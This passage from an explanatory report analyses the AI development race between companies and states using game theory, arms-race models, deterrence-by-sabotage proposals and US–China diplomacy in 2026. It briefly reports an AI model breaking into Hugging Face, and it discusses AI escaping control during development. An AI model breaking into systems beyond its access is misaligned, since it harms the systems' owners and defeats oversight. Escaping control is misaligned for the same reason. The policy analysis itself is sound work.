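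Moonshot removed security material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, even though an open model with strong cyberattack skills was already available. OpenAI tightened its internal controls after its own model broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic paused general releases three months after GLM-5.3 came out. Z.ai had not abandoned a limit in response to anyone, since its previous model also had few effective limits. It resembles developer A, which has a threshold of zero, but in this case the next developer did not follow. However, seven months is a short time, and government pressure and a series of alarming incidents may have mattered more than any company's principles.

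In military work, the pressure comes from a customer. Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses of its models, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. A government that can buy from another supplier loses less when one company refuses, and the company that refuses loses the contract. Such losses make a company readier to give up its limits. In a cascade, a company gives up a limit of its own because another company has done so. A rival's willingness to sell is not enough to show this, and in this case OpenAI was not following a retreat by Anthropic, which was holding out.

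### The race to the top

Safeguards can spread in the same way. If each developer adopts a safeguard once enough others have, one company's example can lead the whole group to adopt it. Anthropic had this in mind when it published its first policy. It considers the policy a partial success in this respect, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies later added filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons.

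Amodei describes how recruits pass the pressure from one company to another. He says many of them choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is a chief executive describing a strategy his company was founded on, and he gives no figures, but his account is believable because AI companies compete for a small pool of researchers.

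The publication dates suggest that companies imitated Anthropic at first, but less so later. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Seven of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, then published theirs within fifteen days of one another in February 2025. Meta's came almost seventeen months after Anthropic's. Many companies had promised such frameworks at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a shared deadline explains the February cluster better than Anthropic's example does.

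Critics of the race to the top reply that pressure on companies to improve does not guarantee that none of them will act unsafely. If a single developer can make a dangerous capability available to everyone, the risk depends most on the company that is slowest to improve, and a race to the top influences that company least.

The frameworks were also less thorough than their spread suggests. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%. If companies reliably copied one another's best practices, the gap between 18% and 54% would be much smaller. The scores cover what companies wrote down in 2025, and some may do more than they promise.

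The upward movement has led to laws in California, New York and the European Union that now require large developers to have a framework. A later retreat cannot easily undo that requirement, although companies still decide most of what their frameworks contain.

Amodei also concedes that a company has more power to raise its rivals' standards when it leads the field, but that leading also speeds the field up. To set a more influential example, Anthropic has to build more capable models, which gives its rivals another reason to hurry.

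## Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

A chain of retreats can occur only among developers that keep their limits as long as enough others do. Developers in a stag hunt behave this way, but those in a prisoner's dilemma race whatever their rivals do. Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles, and the answer affects what could slow the race down.

### Two orders for four payoffs

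In both games, each side either builds or holds back. Let *R* be a side's payoff if both hold back, *T* if it builds alone, *B* if both build, and *S* if it holds back while the other builds. The games rank these payoffs differently:

- prisoner's dilemma: *T* > *R* > *B* > *S*
- stag hunt: *R* > *T* ≥ *B* > *S*

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to hold back needs enforcement, because each side gains by cheating even when it is sure the other will comply. A side in a stag hunt has no reason to cheat if it is sure of the other, so it needs assurance instead. The common claim that any AI treaty would be unstable usually rests on the assumption that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that any change in payoffs or beliefs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt,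 but that the reverse is not true.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most growth but each side sabotages the other. A commentary in Fortune (2026) instead describes the race as a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone.

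The behaviour of AI companies can't show whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both games. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines chess champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so nothing rewards them for the game they are playing.

### The odds at which the game changes

Katja Grace had made the case with numbers in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In Grace's example, a side loses one unit by building and takes ten from the other if it builds alone, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Grace then adds a 50% chance that building, by one side or both, destroys everything both sides have. The average payoff is now −1 for building alone, −6 for each side if both build, and −10 for holding back alone, while mutual restraint still yields 0. Each side therefore does best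 by copying the other. The prisoner's dilemma returns if the odds of destruction are very low, and if they are very high, each side does better not to build, whatever the other does.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, works out where the change happens. To build here means to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Winning the race is worth *W*, losing it to the rival is worth *L*, and a catastrophe is worth *D*, a negative number. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. The chance that the winner loses control of its AI, with catastrophic results, is *p*. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The payoffs are then

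- *R* = 0
- *T* = (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*
- *B* = (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *pD*
- *S* = (1 − *p*)*L* + *pD*

Building alone beats mutual restraint when *T* is above zero, which means when

*p* < *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (*W* = 1, *L* = −1, *D* = −9), the switch comes at 10%.

| Outcome for one side | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds (*R*) | 0 | 0 |
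| It builds alone (*T*) | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build (*B*) | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only the rival builds (*S*) | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| **Game** | **Prisoner's dilemma** | **Stag hunt** |

The condition does not include *L*, the value of losing. Fear of a rival's victory, the basis of the usual case for racing, therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

The switch point depends heavily on the ratio of *D* to *W*, however. It comes at a 1% chance of catastrophe if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and at 50% if the two are equal. The post notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the odds of catastrophe at 10% or more, and concludes that by such estimates an agreement not to build is feasible, at least as far as the game theory goes.

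A commenter objects that the benefit of winning could outweigh the harm of a catastrophe. A successful superintelligence might give its owner the resources of the distant future, or let an ageing executive live for centuries. If the benefit were twice the harm, the switch point would rise to 67%. The author replies that most government decision-makers don't take longer lives into account, but grants that the heads of AI companies might.

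The same formula suggests that the stag hunt fits some kinds of restraint better than others. A superintelligence that escaped control would harm its builder along with everyone else, whereas a filter against cyberattacks mostly protects other people. If releasing a model without the filter earns a company 1, and the resulting attacks would cost the company only 0.5, the switching point is 67%. Below that, the company gains by dropping the filter unilaterally, however much the attacks harm the victims.

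Sometimes both sides would rather both build than both hold back, an order of payoffs that game theorists call Deadlock (*T* > *B* > *R* > *S*). In the post's model, this happens when the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing and the danger is very low. With *L* = −0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, both sides prefer a race over mutual restraint when *p* is below about 2.7%, so neither would want a treaty.

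A race can also be a dilemma overall even if each round is a Deadlock, as in the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Two players who always choose the unsafe option earn 2 each per round, against 1 each for two who always play safe. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. The unsafe players therefore do worse if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%, even though the unsafe option looks better in every round.

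### How much assurance is enough

A side in a stag hunt can rarely be certain of the other. Askell and colleagues give a rule for this. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, a side should hold back when

*qR* + (1 − *q*)*S* > *qT* + (1 − *q*)*B*.

The rule is easier to satisfy when there is more trust, when holding back has a better outcome, or when building has a worse one. With the numbers above, *q* must be greater than (1 − *p*)/(9*p*).

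| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 5% | No level is enough |
| 12% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

The change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at 10% is therefore less abrupt than it sounds. A leader who puts the odds at 12% is in a stag hunt but must still be 81% sure that the rival will hold back, and that assurance may be almost as hard to arrange as enforcement.

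A state's fear of losing affects how much confidence it needs, even though it doesn't affect the switch. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a state that considers total subjection to a rival as bad as human extinction. If *L* is −9 instead of −1, the confidence needed at *p* = 20% rises from 44% to 80%.

Katzke and Futerman are nevertheless optimistic about restraint. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage must also expect a race for it to risk war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Both states should then strongly prefer that neither builds it. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, building alone 2, a race 1 and holding back alone 0. By Askell and colleagues' rule, a state with these payoffs needs to be only 11% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself.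 This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and a treaty would need little enforcement. But their result depends on how much worse building alone is than mutual restraint. The difference is 8 points in their example and only 1 point in the post's at *p* = 20%, and both sets of numbers are illustrative.

According to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If companies can monitor one another only imperfectly, the result is a war of attrition, in which each carries on in the hope that the others will give up first.

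Racing as a precaution can also destroy the mutual assurance that cooperation in a stag hunt depends on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race too. A state that starts racing early because it doubts its rival's restraint may cause the race it feared.

Repetition can encourage cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues note that when the same parties meet repeatedly, a party that cheats today loses the others' cooperation later, so the payoffs may come to resemble a stag hunt. This could apply to safeguards and release policies, which companies revisit with every model. Repetition helps little with a single decision that ends the race, and Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once.

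### One builder who will not stop

Suppose *p* is 20% and one side will build no matter what. The other side gets −1.8 if it joins and −2.6 if it abstains, so it joins, even though it would much prefer that nobody build. In this version of the model, joining is the better choice at any *p* below 100%, because it replaces certain defeat with an even chance of winning and adds no danger.

Companies can end up in a similar position even if none of them is a fanatic. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

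The post's assumption that a second builder adds no danger is doubtful, because two builders may hurry each other into skipping tests. The post supposes that the first superintelligence would defeat or prevent any later one, so that only the winner's mistakes count. If the second builder raises the chance of catastrophe to *p*₂, the expected payoff from joining is −9*p*₂, which is worse than the −2.6 from staying out once *p*₂ exceeds about 29%. A cautious side that expects its entry to raise the danger from 20% to 25% should still join, but one that expects 30% should stay out.

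Grace, writing in Time, compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint, knowing that the ice may break, because someone else might sprint too and would do it less carefully. Whether that makes sense depends partly on how much a second runner strains the ice.

The danger rises further if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe. Two builders with independent 20% risks produce a combined risk of 1 − 0.8², or 36%, so the payoff from joining is −3.24 and the cautious side abstains. In a reply to a comment, the post's author accepts that mutual restraint can then be the only equilibrium across a wide range of odds. With the same payoffs and independent risks, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when each builder's risk is below 10% and a stag hunt only between 10% and about 11%. Above that, each side does better by holding back even if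 the other builds. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), which covers AI that builds better AI, also finds that the game can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on the size of the risk and whether two builders' risks add up.

A side may also keep building because it is behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause to make their work as safe as possible. A state that pauses is slower but may still win, unlike a side that holds back in the forum post. The paper's formulas give the following results if the winner takes everything and small leads matter a lot. The harm from a catastrophe is measured relative to the value of a safe win.

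| Cost of catastrophe | Two equal states | One state that would win 90% of the time at equal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Both race | The leader pauses, the laggard races |
| 3 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | The leader pauses, the laggard races |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the case where only the laggard races "Subversion". The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe more than being overtaken. The laggard races because the leader's pause gives it a chance it would not otherwise have. Better assurance that the leader has paused would not stop the laggard, which already knows this.

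### When the sides disagree about the odds

Two sides may also play different games because they judge the danger differently. In the post's simpler model, suppose one side puts *p* at 5% and the other at 20%. By its own estimate, the first is in a prisoner's dilemma and will build whatever the other does. The second is in a stag hunt by its own estimate, but it can predict that the first will build, so it builds too. As with the unilateralist's curse, the more optimistic judgement decides the outcome, but here the more pessimistic side also acts.

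Assuring the optimist that the other side will hold back would not stop it from building, because it would still gain 0.5 by doing so. But it prefers mutual restraint, worth 0, to a race, worth −0.45, so both sides could accept an agreement with a penalty for cheating of more than 0.5. New evidence could also lead to restraint without any penalty, if it persuaded the optimist that the danger was well above 10%.

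Askell and colleagues described this problem in 2019. A less cautious company sees less harm in taking advantage of others' restraint. More cautious companies expect this, so they trust it less. They also worry more than it does about what would happen if it got ahead.

Even sides that agree can fail to hold back if neither knows what the other believes. Suppose both put *p* at 20%, but each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other puts it at 5%. Each then sees at most a 40% chance that the other will hold back, which is below the 44% they need, so both build. They could tell each other what they believe, but a side that put *p* at 5% would also claim 20%, since it would gain if its rival held back. A delay that costs real money is more convincing than a statement. Roussel and colleagues expect differing beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be to affect when a pause is rational, but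 leave the question to future work.

Rivals may also be uncertain about each other's progress. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study two states that can each gain speed by giving up safety. They compare three cases: neither state knows either one's capability, each knows only its own, or both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead. On balance, public capabilities are safer than each state knowing only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Having no information is never more dangerous than each state knowing only its own capability.

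This complicates the advice to build trust through openness. In a stag hunt, proof that a rival has stopped gives a developer the assurance it needs to stop too, but a leader that learns its rival is only slightly behind may speed up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States could not check this, believed it was far behind, and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The two countries really were close in the race to launch a satellite. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then sped up its delayed satellite programme and reached orbit within four months.

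## Arms races between states, and how far AI resembles them

People usually use "arms race" to mean that one state arms because it thinks its rival is arming, as the United States did when it built up its missiles after Khrushchev's boast. Politicians and company heads often describe AI development in the United States and China the same way. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson worked out when an arms build-up levels off and when it grows without limit. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why states that want only to be safe may still arm against each other.

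### Richardson's equations

Richardson, a Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. In the arms race model, two countries have stocks of arms *x* and *y*, which change over time like this:

- d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Each country arms faster when its rival has more arms, and *k* and *l* measure how strongly each reacts. The burden of a country's own arms slows it down, at rates *a* and *b*. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances, which lead a country to arm even against an unarmed rival.

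Suppose both burdens and both grievances are 1. The table shows how fast each side's stock changes under a weak and a strong reaction when the two stocks are equal.

| Stock on each side | Change with reactions of 0.5 | Change with reactions of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | +1.4 |
| 4 | −1 | +1.8 |
| 10 | −4 | +3 |

With the weak reaction, the sides settle at 2 each. With the strong one, they never settle, and arm faster as their stocks grow. In general, two countries with grievances arm without limit when *kl* is greater than *ab*. Near that threshold, small changes in the reaction have large effects. Increasing the reaction from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the settled stock from 2 to 10, while doubling both grievances instead raises it only to 4.

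More countries make a race harder to contain. Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that a race among three countries may be unstable even if each pair would be stable on its own. If each country adds 0.6 units of arms for every unit that any one rival adds, a race between two of them would settle. With all three, each country adds 1.2 units when both its rivals add one, and the race escalates without limit.

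The evidence for the model is thin. Richardson tested it on the spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth as support. But spending would have grown in the same way if each alliance had been responding only to pressure from its own generals and arms makers. India and Pakistan are one of the better cases. Their military spending followed a fairly steady pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, though the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson did not think the equations made any outcome inevitable, and said they described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

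AI spending is hard to interpret for the same reason. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that China's AI investment was set to reach $98 billion in 2025 and that private AI investment in the United States had reached $110 billion. Large and growing spending in both countries is consistent with an arms race, but also with companies competing for customers.

The burden also differs because a company can sell access to a model and spend the revenue on the next one, while a warship earns nothing. If these sales lowered the burden from 1 to 0.4, a race with reactions of 0.5 would no longer settle.

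### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from this problem, which a stag hunt leaves out. Before 1914, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw it as directed against Britain.

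How bad the dilemma gets depends on whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and whether attacking is easier than defending. Jervis combines these two factors into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others can't tell the two apart** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often all be secure |
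| **Others can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but attack is possible and states must watch for warnings | Doubly stable |

Missiles on submarines come close to the doubly stable case. They can destroy cities in retaliation but are of little use for finding and sinking the other side's submarines, so one side can build more without forcing the other to respond. Land-based missiles can also destroy the enemy's missiles in a first strike, so a rival can't infer much about a state's intentions from its decision to build them.

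Leaders' beliefs about a technology can matter as much as the technology itself. In 1914, European leaders thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so they hurried to mobilise. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this would happen, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that making attack easier can leave states better off, contrary to the usual assumption that it always harms them. In their model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is much easier than attack. As attack becomes easier, their welfare falls at first and then rises.

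### How well AI fits

AI looks dangerous by Jervis's test of whether others can tell defence from attack. A model that finds flaws in a country's software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in a rival's. When defenders searched critical software with Claude Mythos Preview, a suspicious foreign government could not check whether anyone was keeping some of the flaws for attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also argues that attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which would put those uses in the doubly dangerous world. That advantage may not extend to conquering a country, because a state that can't keep hackers out of its power grid may still deter an invasion with nuclear weapons.

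Both classical accounts treat the state as the decision-maker, but Chatham House finds that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private firms make the most consequential decisions about AI. It also finds that governments often lack the expertise and legal authority to examine these firms' models. A president who promised restraint would still have to get companies to comply. A company may also speed up because of a rival in the same city rather than because of China.

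AI progress is harder to observe than a naval programme. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the training method in use inside it. Leads are also short. Amodei estimates a lead of six months to a year over China, which is less time than a shipyard needs to build a battleship. A lead that short matters little unless the leader can use its AI to pull further ahead before the follower catches up.

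The biggest difference between AI and a weapon such as a battleship is that AI may be dangerous to build, not only to use. An AI that escaped control during development could harm its builder and everyone else. Each side therefore has a stake in the other's safety work that rival navies never had.

### Aschenbrenner's case against an agreement

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what their rivals do. In the debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme believed the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters expected a catastrophe if that happened.

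Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the supporters' side of that argument in the case of AI. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from his essay series Situational Awareness (2024), compares the advantage superintelligence could give with the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition, whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two, or even months, might be decisive.

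Aschenbrenner concludes from this that an arms control agreement would be unstable, because "breakout" is too easy. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building 100 more would have gained either side almost nothing. But if both had disarmed completely, a side that secretly built 100 would have had overwhelming power. An agreement not to build superintelligence resembles complete disarmament, since a state that cheated for a few months could end up far ahead.

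The essay instead proposes that democracies build a healthy lead and use part of it to work on safety. With a two-year lead, they could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but with a two-month lead, the same pause would put them four months behind. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, gives a different reason for distrusting an agreement. It claims that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies comply. If so, a treaty would need a way to verify compliance that didn't depend on either country's courts. But the paper supports its claim about China's intentions with comparisons to the Soviet Union and to Germany after Versailles,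 which are weak evidence of what China would do.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a short lead being decisive, even against nuclear weapons. His essay suggests that swarms of tiny drones might disable an enemy's arsenal. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives reasons to doubt this. A state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attacker trying to block every launcher would probably miss some, possibly leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. A state that broke an agreement to gain a lead would benefit much less if it still faced those warheads.

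The strategy also needs a larger lead than anyone has. Amodei estimates that the American lead is at most one year, while Aschenbrenner wants two, and trying to widen it would alarm China. The essay predicts strong incentives to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy pulls away for good. A country seeking a large lead would therefore have to get through a period when its lead is growing and its rival still has time to attack.

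### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the last stage of such a race. Two states are about to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to do so pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe, and that state gets its whole value *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are

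- for the state that moves first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the state that follows: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Moving first is better than following whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and deployment costs 8. The table gives the threshold the AGI's value must exceed for each statement to be true.

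| Statement | Catastrophe costs each state 100 | Catastrophe costs each state 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving first is better than following | 10 | 10 |
| Moving first is better than if nobody deployed | 35 | 60 |
| The two states together gain from deployment | 60 | 110 |

If AGI is worth 20 and a catastrophe is worth −100, the state that moves first expects −12 and the one that follows expects −20. Each prefers to move first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of AGI values that produces this result, from 10 to 35, the suicide region. When the catastrophe is twice as bad, the region widens to between 10 and 60.

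Waiting would also make deployment safer. In the model, the chance that AGI is safe after *τ* years of safety research is 1 − *e*^(−*λτ*). If *λ*, the rate of learning, is 0.5 a year, that chance is 39% after one year, 78% after three and 92% after five. But if a state waits for better odds, its rival may deploy first, when AGI is less likely to be safe.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back survives as long as both sides can retaliate. The payoff from following is then about 0 instead of −20, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

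The race gets worse when a state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its AGI would have an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's a 70% chance. It then believes that moving first would lower everyone's risk by 10 percentage points. If it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, that reduction is worth 10 to it and raises its advantage from moving first from 8 to 18. If it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 200, the extra incentive doubles, so the states most afraid of a catastrophe may have the strongest incentive to move first. Tan counts Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who have justified joining the race in this way.

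The result that the size of the catastrophe doesn't matter depends on the strong assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state waits. Tan states this assumption and treats the race as already under way. A less certain state would compare −12 for deploying now with −20 times the chance that its rival deploys, and should wait if that chance is below 60%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 200, the figures become −32 and −40, and the state should wait if the chance is below 80%. When a state is unsure whether its rival will deploy, a worse catastrophe therefore favours waiting, much as a higher risk can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

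Tan considers voluntary pauses too weak and proposes changing the payoffs. If the follower in the example were guaranteed about 42% of AGI's value, neither state would deploy until that value reached 60, the point at which deployment brings the two states a combined gain. In the model, a deposit of 200, lost by any state that deployed without a safety certificate, would have the same effect if the certificate tracked safety perfectly. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller one would still narrow the suicide region.

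### Deterrence by sabotage

The follower in Tan's model can only watch the leader. Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) think a real state would preemptively attack the leader's project. The state would have reason to attack whether it expected the leader to succeed or to lose control of its AI. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

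Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks. A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then have insiders or hackers secretly sabotage a training run, as the Stuxnet virus sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Defence is difficult because nobody can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and raise the whole project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

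The proposal borrows from nuclear deterrence the idea that protecting yourself can threaten your rival, which Jervis calls a reversal of common sense. In 1972 the superpowers limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects. They also want each side to know what would provoke an attack, data centres to be far from cities, and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services such as chatbots. They see the standoff as temporary, and expect states to accept more inspection so they can build better AI without being attacked.

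Unlike a treaty, the threat of sabotage doesn't require rivals to trust each other. It also answers part of Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout, because a state that expects sabotage can't count on achieving dominance. But the threat works only if rivals can detect an attempt at dominance in time, and AI progress is hard to observe. Rivals also need a clear way to distinguish such an attempt from normal business, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list drawing that line among the problems that no technical fix will settle. A company that improves its models a little every month may never take a step that seems to justify a war.

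*Against racing to AGI* agrees that deterrence could slow both sides, but doubts that the mild forms of sabotage will stay available. It points out that better AI could improve surveillance and cyberdefence until covert attacks no longer worked. States could then threaten only missile strikes, a dangerously unstable situation.

Secrecy causes problems even while covert attacks still work. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so sabotage can pass for an accident. A state may therefore not notice that it has been punished, or may blame a rival for its own bug. An attack that corrupts a model's training without ruining the model could also leave the owner with a powerful system whose faults nobody understands.

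### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think the arms race comparison does harm even where it is wrong. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the rhetoric of an AI race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that military competition in AI was not an arms race, but that believing it was one could lead states to field systems they had not properly tested. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned whether China was racing the United States to superintelligence.

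*Against Aschenbrenner* applies the objection to the essay, arguing that Aschenbrenner's story of national survival helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. It draws on research by Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to remove existential threats in the twentieth century because they treated those threats as matters of national defence rather than as threats to humanity.

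Richardson's model shows how speeches about a race could intensify it. If they make each side react more strongly to the other, a modest build-up can become a large one or never level off. Jervis describes a similar effect in the stag hunt, where a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them a reason to doubt that hunter.

American leaders have talked this way. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes President Trump declaring that "America is going to win it". It is harder to show that such talk has changed what China does, because American limits on chip exports and the money to be made from AI give China reasons to build its own industry whatever anybody says. The critics' case is stronger against people who argue that a Chinese rush to build superintelligence justifies dropping safeguards, because they need evidence about China's aims as well as its models.

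### What the two governments did in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel between the two countries. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

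In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and that the commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim. The United States tightened its limits on advanced chips shortly before the two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is a commercial form of the security dilemma, in which each government can call its own controls defensive and see the other's as an attempt to hold it back.

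At Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" and talked about superintelligence without defining it. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported that they remained far apart on international rules, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over chips and export controls were unresolved. The most specific result concerned military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Keeping that promise would not slow either country's AI development, so it is a poor test of whether either would give up an advantage.

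Chatham House had judged cooperation nearly impossible. In its view, the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China can't accept outside inspectors with access to model weights and training. It expected lasting rules only after a crisis. The talks went further than that forecast suggested, but they dealt with neither obstacle. The September channel could still be useful before any treaty exists, because a government that suspected sabotage after a failed training run would have somebody to ask before it retaliated.

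## Models and experiments on trading safety for speed

In the games described so far, each side either builds or holds back. But many decisions at an AI company are matters of degree, such as whether to test a new model for two weeks or two months. Researchers have modelled how much safety rivals give up for speed, and have had people and language models play out such a race.

### A race between skill and caution

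*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect the risk because those teams never finish.

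A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, just as the state in Katzke and Futerman's paper considers subjection as bad as extinction.

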